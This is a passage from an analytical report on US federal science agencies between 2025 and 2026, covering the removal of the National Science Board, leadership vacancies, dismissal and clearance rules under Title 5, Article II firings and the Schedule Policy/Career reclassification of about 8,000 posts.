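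The National Science Board also leads NSF, setting its policy within priorities chosen by the president and Congress and approving major programs. Members serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up every two years, so the board would normally carry experience from one administration to the next. On April 24, 2026, the administration dismissed all 22 members by email, according to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026). The dismissals left NSF with no board, director or deputy director, as Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026) reported.

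The White House cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Arthrex*, which it said raised doubts about whether people without Senate confirmation could exercise the board's powers. Jefferson Powell, a constitutional scholar at Duke University, replied that firing the members would not solve that problem, because any replacements would also lack Senate confirmation, which Congress stopped requiring for board members in 2012. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, defended the firings by saying that every president expects advisers to serve in line with the administration's priorities. That is a reasonable view of advisers, but the law also gave the board decision-making powers.

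In March 2026 the president nominated James O'Neill, an investor and former health official, to be NSF director. He would be the first without a background in science or engineering. On November 18 a Senate committee dropped its vote on him. Its Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, questioned O'Neill's independence, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel drops vote on Trump’s pick to head National Science Foundation*. The White House has not withdrawn the nomination. Stone plans to leave at the end of December, and an October staff memo named no replacement.

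The empty posts have also become a legal issue. Researchers sued NSF in November, arguing that it could not close the social science directorate without a director and without consulting the board, as Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit* reported. If the court agrees, vacant leadership posts could make an agency's major decisions easier to overturn.

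### Cybersecurity agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, also spent most of 2025 under acting leaders. Its director, Jen Easterly, left at the inauguration, and the Senate did not confirm the president's nominee, Sean Plankey, that year. The National Security Agency, which shares a leader with the military's Cyber Command, had an acting head from April 2025 until March 2026. The Senate then confirmed Joshua Rudd 71 to 29, although some Democrats objected that he lacked cybersecurity experience, according to ECNS's *U.S. Senate approves Joshua Rudd as leader of NSA and Cyber Command* (2026).

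### Do vacancies lower performance?

The damage that vacancies do is hard to measure. Troubled agencies are more likely to lose their leaders and may struggle to attract new ones, so in a simple comparison, problems that came before a vacancy could look like its effects. Much of the evidence is therefore indirect.

*Leading Together* (Condreay, Galina and colleagues, 2022) compared survey scores for employees' satisfaction and commitment in more than 300 parts of agencies between 2013 and 2020. Those under career executives averaged 66.1, compared with 62.1 under Senate-confirmed appointees and about 61 under noncareer executives. One explanation the paper proposes, but does not test, is that appointees leave sooner and their posts stay empty longer. Career executives also tend to run smaller organizations that are closer to the daily work, which could raise scores by itself.

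The career leaders in the study held their posts permanently and could plan accordingly, so it does not show that an agency does well when a career deputy fills in for an absent appointee. Lewis found that programs did better under managers with longer tenure or fixed terms, which suggests that stability helps, but this finding doesn't isolate the effect of an empty post either. It is reasonable to think that vacancies lower performance, but these studies don't show by how much.

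### When senior career staff leave

A change of president can also drive out the career executives who are supposed to provide stability. To measure this, Bolton and colleagues used personnel records from 1988 to 2011 for about 3.5 million civilian employees outside the Defense Department. They estimated each employee's chance of leaving government in a given year, adjusting for age, education, occupation, agency, length of service and local unemployment.

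In a new president's first year, the departure rate among career executives rose from 7.7 to 9.3 percent, or about 110 extra departures from a group of 7,000. Among supervisors in general, the rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Staff in grades GS-13 to GS-15, who include many senior specialists, were slightly less likely to leave than in other years, perhaps because departures above them opened up promotions. The first-year figures include 1989, when one Republican succeeded another, but the results were similar for changes of party alone.

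Politics had a larger effect in some agencies than in others. Bolton and colleagues used expert ratings to identify liberal agencies under Republican presidents and conservative agencies under Democratic ones. They also measured each agency's importance to the president by the share of the State of the Union address devoted to its policy area. The table gives the estimated share of career executives who leave over three years. Each row adds one condition to those above it.

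| Condition | Career executives leaving within three years |
|---|---|
| High-priority agency, no political mismatch, no change of president | 19.75% |
| One of the three years follows a change of president | 21.16% |
| The agency's politics also differ from the president's | 23.98% |
| The agency is also a low priority for the president | 25.85% |

The total increase is about 6 percentage points, or 30.9 percent of the starting rate. The effect of political mismatch was largest in the third year and disappeared after that. An agency that loses no executives in the first few months of a new administration may therefore still lose them later.

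In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu found no political cycles in civil service turnover between 1997 and 2019. The two results are compatible because 110 extra departures at the top would barely change turnover across the whole workforce. Both studies suggest that most scientists and engineers stay when the administration changes.

In its first year, the second Trump administration lost 28 percent of career executives, about three times the usual first-year departure rate. The gap is probably wider, because the 28 percent figure is net of any new executives who joined.

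### Can career deputies keep the work running?

Defenders of the system can reply that a vacancy at the top matters little if an experienced deputy takes over, which is often true for routine work. When NASA announced that its head of human spaceflight, Lori Glaze, would retire at the end of 2026, it also named her deputy, Joel Montalbano, to take over the next day. Few outside nominees could match his knowledge of the programs and staff.

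An agency can promote a career deputy to lead it temporarily only if it still has one. The career Senior Executive Service (SES) is now at its smallest in at least 25 years, according to the Partnership for Public Service, and political appointees without Senate confirmation are filling some of the vacancies. These appointees tend to leave quickly, so an agency may need a second temporary leader before it gets a permanent one.

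Career deputies also need enough authority to make decisions and enough job security to give unwelcome advice. A few months without a confirmed leader may do little harm if the deputy can approve spending and the agency's plans are already settled. A longer gap forces the deputy either to postpone major decisions or to make them without the backing that confirmation brings. At NSF, the deputy director also needs Senate confirmation, and both that post and the director's were empty, so the chief of staff did the work.

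## What job protections stop and what they leave open

Career staff can give unwelcome advice more safely if their superiors can't dismiss them for it. Their protection from dismissal comes mainly from Title 5 of the US Code, which contains most federal law on government employment. Title 5 makes it slow to dismiss a single tenured employee and lets the employee challenge the decision. It does much less to stop an agency from abolishing a scientist's unit, assigning the scientist other work or withdrawing their security clearance. Its protections also depend on enforcement bodies, and the president has gained much more control over those bodies since 2025.

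### Dismissing a tenured scientist

Suppose a metallurgist has worked at a federal laboratory for ten years, and her managers want to dismiss her for falsifying time sheets. They would normally use Chapter 75 of Title 5, which covers misconduct. The laboratory must give her at least 30 days' written notice with specific reasons. It can shorten the notice only if it has reasonable cause to believe she committed a crime punishable by imprisonment. She has at least seven days to reply, orally and in writing, and may bring a lawyer. The laboratory must then give her its decision and reasons in writing.

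The Constitution requires part of this procedure. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that public employees who can be dismissed only for cause must have a chance to respond before they lose their jobs. Congress therefore can't deny that chance to employees it protects in this way, but it can choose not to protect them.

The metallurgist has 30 days to appeal to the MSPB, where an administrative judge hears the case. The laboratory must prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the misconduct occurred. It must also show that the misconduct affected the efficiency of the service and that dismissal was a reasonable penalty. The board weighs 12 factors when it reviews the penalty, including the seriousness of the offense, the employee's record and how the agency treated others who did the same thing. It can replace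 dismissal with a lighter penalty, such as a suspension.

If the managers say her work is poor, they can use Chapter 43 instead. They must first tell her which critical part of the job she is failing and give her a formal opportunity to improve, which often lasts 30 to 90 days. After that, the agency needs less proof than in a misconduct case.

| Stage | Misconduct (Chapter 75) | Poor performance (Chapter 43) |
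|---|---|---|
| Before notice | No improvement period | Formal opportunity to improve |
| Notice | At least 30 days | At least 30 days |
| Reply | At least 7 days, orally and in writing | A reasonable time, orally and in writing |
| Proof on appeal | Preponderance of the evidence | Substantial evidence: enough that a reasonable person might agree, even if others would not |
| Penalty on appeal | The MSPB can reduce it | The MSPB can't reduce it |

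Managers may also use Chapter 75 for poor performance. They can then skip the improvement period but must meet the higher standard of proof.

*Santos v. NASA* (2021), a case about a NASA engineer, made Chapter 43 harder for agencies to use. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which reviews most MSPB decisions, held that an agency must also prove that the employee's work was unacceptable before the improvement period began. Without that requirement, a manager could put a competent employee through a demanding improvement plan and dismiss them for failing it.

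The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2015 that dismissing a permanent employee for poor performance takes six months to a year, and sometimes longer. Much of that time goes into documenting the problem and giving the employee a chance to improve. The appeal comes afterward, when the employee is usually no longer working or being paid.

An employee can win the first stage of an appeal and still not return to work. In February 2025 the Justice Department dismissed two assistant chief immigration judges, who are department employees, not members of the judicial branch. An administrative judge ordered their reinstatement. While the department sought review by the members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, it paid the two judges but kept them away from work. The law allows this when an agency decides that an employee's return would be too disruptive. The board's decision in *Jackler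 and Jaroch Consolidation v. Department of Justice* (2026) ended the appeals in the department's favor 13 months after the dismissals. A technical team could lose a specialist for just as long, even if the specialist eventually won.

### Ways around the dismissal rules

Managers can skip most of these steps if the scientist is still on probation. They need only give her written notice explaining why her work or conduct falls short. She can appeal on only a few grounds, mainly that the agency acted for partisan political reasons or because of her marital status. OPM now decides new appeals of this kind.

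An executive order of April 2025 further weakened the position of probationary employees. New employees used to gain tenure automatically unless the agency dismissed them. Now their appointment ends with the probationary period unless the agency certifies that keeping them would advance the public interest. An agency can therefore lose a newly trained specialist because a manager refuses or forgets to sign a certification.

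An agency needs an organizational reason for a reduction in force, such as a shortage of money or a reorganization. It doesn't have to show that anyone performed badly, because it is eliminating jobs. It groups similar jobs within a defined part of the agency and ranks the people who hold them. By statute, the ranking must consider type of appointment, military service, length of service and performance. Employees normally receive 60 days' notice, and some can take the jobs of lower-ranked colleagues.

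These rules protect individuals better than they protect teams. If a laboratory cuts two of its ten metallurgists, the ranking limits its choice of which two. If it abolishes the whole metallurgy group and defines that group as a separate unit, the ranking protects none of them, because it only compares people within the unit. An agency may not use a layoff as a pretext for dismissing a particular person, but courts rarely question managers' decisions about which work to stop. Agencies used layoffs and probationary dismissals on a large scale in 2025.

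Term employees are even easier to remove, because an agency can let the appointment expire. After the first year, a specialist on a two-year term may gain the right to appeal a dismissal during the term, but not a refusal to renew it. NASA Force recruits could therefore have some protection during a project and still lose their jobs at its end with no right to appeal.

Managers can also reassign the metallurgist to different work. If her grade and pay stay the same, she generally can't appeal to the MSPB. If she refuses the reassignment, the agency can begin dismissal under Chapter 75 and will usually win if it had a genuine management reason for reassigning her. For career executives, the statute itself makes refusal a ground for removal.

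In 2017 the Interior Department used this power on Joel Clement, a senior executive who worked on the dangers climate change poses to Alaska Native communities. It moved him, at the same grade and pay, to an office that collects royalties from oil and gas companies. Clement filed a whistleblower complaint and resigned a few months later, so the department lost his expertise. The department's inspector general examined his transfer and those of other executives but could not determine whether they were lawful, because the department had not documented its reasons.

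### Security clearances

An agency can also end a scientist's work by revoking her security clearance, if her job requires one. In the leading case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base in Washington state, because of his criminal record and past drinking problems. It then dismissed him because the job required one.

The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 that the MSPB could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. It held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting who can be trusted with secrets is the executive branch's job. An agency therefore does not have to prove to an outside body that the employee was untrustworthy. The board may check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the agency denied or revoked it, and whether the agency followed the dismissal procedure. If a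 statute or rule gives the employee a right to transfer to a job without access to secrets, the board may also consider whether the agency should have made that transfer.

*Egan* also covers some employees who never see classified information. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), the full Federal Circuit applied it to an accounting technician and a commissary employee in the Defense Department. Neither needed a clearance, but the department had designated their posts as "sensitive". If an agency designates more posts this way, the MSPB can fully review fewer of its dismissals.

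Employees who lose a security clearance have some protection inside the executive branch. A 1995 executive order entitles them to a written explanation, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel within the agency. An agency head can withhold any of these steps by certifying that providing it would damage national security. Congress has also prohibited agencies from revoking a clearance to punish whistleblowing, but it left enforcement mainly to the agencies and their inspectors general. While a review continues, the agency can suspend the employee without pay.

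Staff at intelligence agencies have weaker job rights even while they keep their clearances. CIA employees can't appeal a dismissal to the MSPB, and the agency's director may dismiss anyone when the director considers it advisable in the national interest. At the National Security Agency (NSA), only certain military veterans have ordinary appeal rights. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that a dismissed CIA employee could still bring constitutional claims in court. The employee would have to prove that the agency violated a constitutional right, which is much harder than making the agency justify its decision.

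#### Robert Oppenheimer

The government's best-known use of this power against a scientist came in 1954. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He later opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb while chairing the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee. In December 1953, when he was only a consultant to the commission, it suspended his clearance over his past communist associations, his honesty with security officers and his conduct in the hydrogen bomb debate.

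A three-member board heard the case for about four weeks in the spring of 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The majority's reasons included his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The commission upheld the recommendation 4 to 1 on June 29, a day before his contract expired. It based its decision on his character and associations rather than his technical advice. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, dissented.

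Oppenheimer received a hearing, but it was unfair. The FBI had wiretapped his conversations with his lawyers and passed information to the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision, finding that the commission had violated its own rules. The case is most relevant to technical staff because the charges mixed real security questions with a dispute over his advice, so outsiders could not easily tell which had decided the outcome.

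#### The revocations of 2025

The second Trump administration has revoked clearances without individual hearings. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the revocation of any clearances still held by 49 former intelligence officials who had signed a public letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. In April 2025 he ordered the revocation of any clearance held by Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had said the 2020 election was secure. Most of these people had left government, so the immediate harm was to their private work and to agencies that might have sought their advice.

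The revocations also reached current staff. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that 37 current and former officials had lost their clearances, including Vinh Nguyen, a senior NSA data scientist who worked on artificial intelligence. Gabbard accused members of the group of politicizing or mishandling intelligence but did not publish evidence against each of them. Nguyen had earlier served as a national intelligence officer for cyber issues, so his AI work may have had nothing to do with the decision, but the NSA would lose his expertise either way.

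Courts may not apply *Egan* to every revocation. In December 2025 a federal district judge, Amir Ali, temporarily blocked the revocation of the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Ali distinguished an individual security assessment, which courts generally can't second-guess, from a summary punishment imposed outside the normal process. The government appealed. Even if the distinction survives, a revocation that goes through the normal process will be much harder to challenge.

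### The bodies that enforce the rules

These protections are weaker if nobody enforces them. The MSPB needs two of its three members to issue final decisions, and it lacked that quorum from January 2017 to March 2022. Its administrative judges kept hearing cases, but appeals from their rulings piled up. The members who arrived in 2022 took about three years to clear a backlog of 3,800 cases, according to Talking Points Memo's *Judge Permanently Reinstates Civil Service Board Member Unlawfully Fired By Trump*.

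President Trump dismissed one of those members, Cathy Harris, in February 2025 without giving a reason. A district judge reinstated her, reasoning that senior officials could otherwise break the personnel rules and press the board to ignore it. The Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while the case continued, and the board again went months without a quorum, until October 2025.

The legal dispute over Harris ended in June 2026, after the Supreme Court ruled on the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The six-justice majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the officials who exercise it. On the same day, the court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the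 Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The next day it declined to hear Harris's case, leaving in place a ruling that the president may dismiss MSPB members at will.

The board has since stopped describing itself as independent. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) also report in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* that the administration moved the attorneys who draft the board's decisions into Schedule Policy/Career, which removed their protection against dismissal. They argue that employees no longer receive an impartial hearing from the board. That goes somewhat further than the evidence. A member whom the president can dismiss may still judge a routine case fairly, and the risk of unfairness is greatest when the White House cares about the result.

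Employees who lose at the MSPB have 60 days to appeal to the Federal Circuit, whose judges have life tenure. This is an important safeguard, but the court reviews the board's decision and does not hold a new trial. By then, an employee may have gone a year or more without pay.

The Office of Special Counsel has changed even more abruptly. President Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. A court briefly reinstated Dellinger, and while back in office, he asked the MSPB to suspend the dismissals of thousands of probationary employees at the Department of Agriculture, which it did. After an appeals court allowed his removal, Dellinger dropped his lawsuit. The office, under new leadership but the same statute, later ended its effort on behalf of dismissed probationary employees.

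Scientists may need the office's protection if they report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to public health or safety. Since 2012 the law has also protected employees who report the censorship of research or technical information, if the censorship would lead to one of these harms. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the agency must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is a higher standard of proof than the agency must meet in an ordinary misconduct case.

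Whistleblowers can take such a case to the MSPB themselves if the office has not acted within 120 days. Victims of most other prohibited practices generally depend on the office to bring a case. The law does not protect a scientist merely for disagreeing with a policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), the statute on prohibited practices also excludes jobs of a confidential or policy-making character, a category the administration has sought to widen.

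### Dismissal under Article II

The administration also claims a power to dismiss some career staff without using Title 5. In February 2025 Mary Comans, FEMA's chief financial officer, received a notice removing her "effective immediately". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Comans v. Executive Office of the President*, the notice cited only Article II of the Constitution, which establishes the presidency, as authority for the dismissal. The Justice Department relied on the same claim to dismiss immigration judges and prosecutors.

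The theory applies to "inferior officers", a constitutional category between agency heads and ordinary employees, who exercise significant legal authority under a superior's supervision. The government argues that the reasoning in *Slaughter* covers them too, since a president can't be responsible for executing the law without control over the people who execute it. This argument has some force, because a prosecutor or an immigration judge can alter a person's life, and voters can hold only the president to account for how they use that power.

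However, a Supreme Court precedent, *United States v. Perkins* (1886), goes against the government. The Navy had dismissed a cadet engineer to save money, although the law required a failed examination or a court-martial first. The Court ruled for the engineer, holding that when Congress lets department heads appoint inferior officers, it may also restrict those officers' removal. *Slaughter* did not overrule *Perkins*, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the newer ruling may have called *Perkins* into question.

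#### How the MSPB and the courts have ruled

In March 2026, the MSPB accepted much of the government's theory in the case of the two immigration judges. It found that they were inferior officers because they could issue subpoenas and make decisions that might become final. Under the board's test, Congress could still protect them if they had only limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. The board found that their authority was too great and dismissed the appeals for lack of jurisdiction.

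The ruling has limits. The Merit Systems Protection Board emphasized that an agency can't escape review merely by citing Article II, and that the government's argument did not apply to the many protected employees who are not inferior officers. In June 2026 the Federal Circuit agreed to review the case as a full court, which courts of appeals rarely do. The Justice Department and the board had filed briefs by early September, according to the Fed Circuit Blog (2026).

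District courts have been less receptive. In July 2026 Judge Michael Nachmanoff ruled for Comans, holding that *Perkins* still governed. He granted her a hearing to clear her name, Law & Crime reported, but did not order her immediate return to work or to FEMA's payroll.

Judge Jesse Furman reached a similar conclusion on October 26, 2026, in the case of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan and the daughter of former FBI director James Comey. The Justice Department had dismissed her in July 2025 without notice or a stated reason, after six straight years of "outstanding" reviews. Furman held that the attorney general may dismiss prosecutors only for the reasons and by the procedures in the Civil Service Reform Act, and that Article II does not override those limits. He found that neither *Slaughter* nor the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on presidential immunity dealt with inferior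 officers. In an earlier opinion in the case, excerpted by the SDNY Blog, he had found no example between 1883 and 1978 of a president or agency removing a career civil servant under Article II alone.

Furman ordered back pay and reinstated Comey retroactively, but only until December 2025, when she accepted another job. He did not decide whether the government had dismissed her for political reasons, and he left her free speech claim for later. IBTimes UK's *Judge Rules Trump DOJ Unlawfully Fired Maurene Comey* notes that the department can still dismiss prosecutors if it follows the statute.

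The government said it would appeal and has not changed its position. Three days after the ruling, it told a Massachusetts court that another dismissed immigration judge had been an at-will employee (Briseño, 2026, *DOJ Says Immigration Judge Isn't Shielded From Removal*). In early December, a judge allowed a further immigration judge's challenge to proceed, without settling whether the dismissal was lawful (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). District court rulings don't bind other judges or the MSPB, so the pending Federal Circuit decision will probably matter more to most federal employees.

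#### Where employees can sue

Employees must also find a court that will hear their case. The Civil Service Reform Act normally sends dismissal cases to the MSPB first. Comans and Comey avoided this requirement because the government had relied on Article II, rather than the Act, to dismiss them. In Comans's case, the government first told the MSPB that the board had no power over an Article II dismissal, then told the court that her case belonged before the MSPB.

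Employees have had less success arguing that they can bypass the board because it is no longer independent. An appeals court took that argument seriously in 2025, in a case about limits on immigration judges' public speaking. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2026 because neither side had raised the point. Two justices added that courts can't rewrite the system just because the president has changed who runs it. The immigration judges' association asked the Supreme Court to take up the dispute again in November, claiming that courts in different regions now disagree (Wagner, 2026, *‘Gagged’ immigration judges return to Supreme Court, asserting ‘First Amendment black hole’*).

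#### What it would mean for technical staff

A metallurgist who runs tests and reports the results is almost certainly an employee, so the Article II theory would not apply to her even if the government won. This is less clear for technical officials who make binding decisions, such as approving a product or refusing a license. Comans was a close case, according to Baker and colleagues. She supervised about 450 people and administered a budget of roughly $45 billion, but most of her work resembled that of a senior employee. They conclude that she was probably an inferior officer because FEMA's regulations let her approve certain disaster costs.

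If the courts abandon *Perkins*, Congress would have to weigh officials' power against their job security when it designs a technical agency. Giving a safety official the legal power to block a dangerous project would make their findings harder to ignore, but it might let the president dismiss them at will. An official who could only advise would have a more secure job.

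## Schedule F and its successor, Schedule Policy/Career

The Article II theory would affect only officials with significant legal authority. Schedule Policy/Career can cover employees of much lower rank, because it relies on an exception that Congress wrote into Title 5. In June 2026 President Trump used that exception to end the dismissal protections of about 8,000 career employees. Most are managers, lawyers, or budget and policy staff, but some have scientific titles and others help decide which research the government funds.

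### The phrase in the statute

The dismissal rules in Title 5 do not apply to excepted service posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character". The president decides whether a post has that character if the president exempted it from the competitive service, and OPM decides if OPM exempted it. For posts that Congress exempted, either the president or the agency head can decide.

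Congress defined none of the four terms. OPM's final rule on the new schedule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), shortens them to "policy-influencing", which is broader in ordinary English. For example, a chemist whose measurements lead to a pollution limit influences policy without making or advocating it.

For about four decades, administrations applied the phrase to political appointees. Part of it came from Schedule C, which President Eisenhower created in 1953 for confidential or policy-determining posts. In 1990 Congress gave most employees in the excepted service the right to appeal a dismissal but kept the exception for positions covered by the phrase. A House committee report explained that people in those positions had little expectation of staying beyond the administration that appointed them, which is much truer of a political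 aide than of a chemist who has worked in the same laboratory for 20 years.

The first Trump administration instead read the words as describing the character of a post, whose holder need not be a political appointee. OPM also relies on *Leonard v. Douglas*, a 1963 case in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, allowed an agency to remove an employee from a policy-making post because his superiors thought him unsuited to advancing their policies. On this view, the new schedule restores a power that agencies used to have. The text alone allows either reading, so much of the legal dispute concerns what Congress understood the phrase to mean in 1978 and 1990.

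### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

| Date | Action | Effect on career staff |
|---|---|---|
| October 21, 2020 | Executive Order 13957 | Created Schedule F for career posts that influence policy |
| January 22, 2021 | Executive Order 14003 | Abolished Schedule F |
| April 2024 | OPM rule | Limited the statutory phrase to political appointments |
| January 20, 2025 | Executive Order 14171 | Revived the schedule as Schedule Policy/Career |
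| February 6, 2026 | OPM rule, in effect from March 9 | Repealed the 2024 safeguards |
| June 3, 2026 | Executive Order 14410 | Moved the first posts |

President Trump created Schedule F two weeks before the 2020 election, and most agencies did not have time to act on it. OPM approved a request from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to reclassify 415 employees, but the Government Accountability Office later found that no posts had been moved into it, according to the website longform.social. President Biden abolished the schedule on his third day in office.

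The Biden administration then tried to prevent a revival of Schedule F with a 2024 rule. According to OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025), which proposed repealing that rule, it confined the statutory phrase to political appointments and let employees appeal to the MSPB over transfers into policy-influencing schedules. Career employees whose posts were moved against their will also kept the protections they had already earned.

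OPM can repeal a rule by issuing another, which was the weakness of this approach. The 2024 rule still forced the second Trump administration to go through public notice and comment, and more than a year passed between the president's order of January 2025 and the final rule. OPM received 40,500 comments, of which about 94 percent opposed the proposal and 5 percent supported it. These percentages are not a reliable measure of public opinion, since unions and advocacy groups encourage people to comment, but the comments matter legally because an agency must respond to significant objections.

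### How a post moves

The agency head first identifies posts that fit the statutory phrase and would not normally change hands with the presidency. Under the 2020 order, a post might qualify if its holder helped develop regulations, supervised attorneys, had substantial discretion over how the agency uses its legal powers, or worked with confidential policy proposals alongside senior appointees. In January 2025, guidance from OPM (2025) added discretion over grants, such as drafting funding announcements or recommending recipients.

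The agency head then sends OPM a petition with a written explanation for each choice. The OPM director reviews it and recommends posts to the president, who makes the final decision by executive order. Agencies had to submit preliminary lists by April 20, 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The president signed his list more than 13 months later.

In *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, Kupor (2026) told agencies to date every conversion June 3, the day of the order, and gave them until June 10 to notify employees. Some employees may therefore have lost their protections several days before they found out. They had no hearing beforehand, and the 2026 rule had already repealed the right to appeal to the MSPB.

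The order identifies the posts it moves by job title and by the number of a position description, a document that sets out a job's duties and that several people can share. Under the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), a post stays in the schedule even if the agency renumbers it or moves it to another office, so an agency can't restore a valued specialist's protection by reorganizing the team.

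Agency heads can propose moving posts into Schedule Policy/Career from the competitive service and from Schedules A, B and D. They cannot propose posts in the Senior Executive Service (SES), so career executives remain under their own rules. As a result, the director of a large laboratory may have more formal protection than a branch chief two levels below.

### What the holder loses and keeps

| Matter | Tenured employee before the move | The same employee afterward |
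|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for misconduct | Proven cause, 30 days' notice and a chance to reply | None of these required by Title 5 |
| Dismissal for poor work | Usually a formal opportunity to improve | No such opportunity required |
| Appeal | To the MSPB, then the Federal Circuit | None under Title 5 |
| Retaliation for whistleblowing | Office of Special Counsel or the MSPB | The employee's own agency |
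| Hiring for the post | On merit | On merit |
| Student loan help and retention payments | Under existing agreements | Under existing agreements |
| Severance pay | Normally available after a layoff | Unavailable if the agency cites poor performance or misconduct in writing |

*Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that employees also lose the right to appeal suspensions and demotions to the MSPB. This gives managers a way to penalize specialists while keeping their skills. For example, a manager could demote an inconvenient analyst, who would have no outside body to ask for review.

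The Office of Special Counsel loses its role because the law on prohibited personnel practices has an exception for the same kinds of post. The 2026 rule instead requires each agency to adopt its own policy against such practices, including retaliation. If a branch chief reports that an agency head suppressed a safety finding and then loses their job, officials who answer to that agency head may decide whether it was retaliation. OPM has issued a template for these policies, but this doesn't replace the Office of Special Counsel as an investigator from outside the agency.

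Courts offer only limited help. In *United States v. Fausto* (1988), the Supreme Court held that employees whom Congress had left out of the dismissal appeals system could not sue under other statutes instead. The decision did not settle whether they could bring constitutional claims, such as a claim that an agency dismissed them for protected speech. Federal discrimination law still applies, and employees keep any competitive status they held, which makes it easier to move to another competitive service job.

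The June order also directed agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for Schedule Policy/Career staff and OPM to create a presidential award for them. The bonuses and award could make some of these jobs more attractive, although the people who can grant a bonus can also dismiss the recipient at will.

### Fifty thousand expected, about 8,000 moved

OPM had estimated that about 50,000 posts, or 2 percent of the federal workforce, could move into the schedule, according to E&E News' *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*. The first order covered about 16 percent of that estimate. A senior official told reporters that the president had chosen to focus on the most senior career officials who make policy, MeriTalk reported.

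Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in 54 major agencies on the order's 229-page list. The Defense Department had the most, followed by Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Treasury and Commerce. The counts roughly follow the size of each agency's workforce, with large exceptions. OMB, with 518 employees, had 137 positions on the list, while the Department of Agriculture, with more than 74,000 employees, had 81.

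About 97 percent of the posts are at grade GS-15 or above, according to FedManager's *Schedule Policy/Career Takes Effect as Agencies Begin 8,000 Employee Conversions*. Most of the lower-graded posts are at OMB. FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* lists chief information officers and their deputies among those affected.

Senior posts do not always involve policy work, however. Bednar found that many listed posts deal with internal matters such as purchasing, personnel and budgets. The Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* makes a similar point about the attorneys who judge whether an agency's actions are legal and the officers who carry out its budget. Such staff can delay a political decision, but they can also determine whether a laboratory gets new equipment. Reclassifying their posts may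 therefore affect a scientific team even if none of its own posts are reclassified.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, put the number of scientific posts at up to 816. This figure is best treated as an upper limit because the public list gives titles and code numbers but no duties, so it doesn't show how much of a "health scientist's" job is research, management or policy. The list also omits the number of people in each post. At the Environmental Protection Agency, a single position description number appears under at least seven titles, from "Regulatory Impact Analyst" to "Supervisory Congressional Affairs Specialist".

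Wagner (2026) reported in July, in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, that the administration's limited documentation had hindered efforts to determine the order's scope. The administration could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the position descriptions and the number of employees under each.

### The list at the science agencies

The table below counts the position description numbers in the White House list for seven agencies. The numbers of employees could be higher.

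| Agency | Position descriptions | Main kinds of post |
|---|---|---|
| US Geological Survey | 3 | Management analysts and a senior administrator |
| NIST | 4 | Policy advisers and their supervisors |
| NSF | 6 | Grant managers, a senior adviser and a biological science administrator |
| NASA | 7 | Legislative affairs, program and management staff |
| NIH | 20, plus a broad category of grant officials | Research leaders, science administrators, policy and communications staff |
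| CDC | About 95 | Public health advisers and analysts, health scientists |
| Department of Energy | About 100 | Attorneys, program managers, budget and policy staff |

The order did not cover the core technical workforce at NIST, NASA or the Geological Survey, where none of the listed titles is for a bench scientist or an engineer. The NIST entries do not name the AI testing center, though one of the policy advisers could work there.

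The Energy Department's list also contains few scientific posts. Lawyers and program managers account for about 60 of its roughly 100 position descriptions, and the Office of Science, which funds much of the country's physics research, has only two, for a program manager and a supervisory financial specialist. Three offices that fund energy projects together have 23 program manager descriptions. All but one of these have code numbers containing "BIL" or "IRA", which probably refer to the infrastructure and climate laws that President Biden signed. Most researchers at the department's national laboratories work for contractors, so the schedule doesn't apply to them.

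The order reaches furthest into research at the two health agencies, the CDC and NIH. It lists 42 CDC position descriptions with scientific titles, including 16 for health scientists whose titles don't include "supervisory" and two for epidemiologists. At NIH, it lists the deputy directors for research inside the agency and for research the agency funds elsewhere. It also lists three descriptions for "Health Scientist Administrator", a title NIH commonly gives to scientists who oversee grants.

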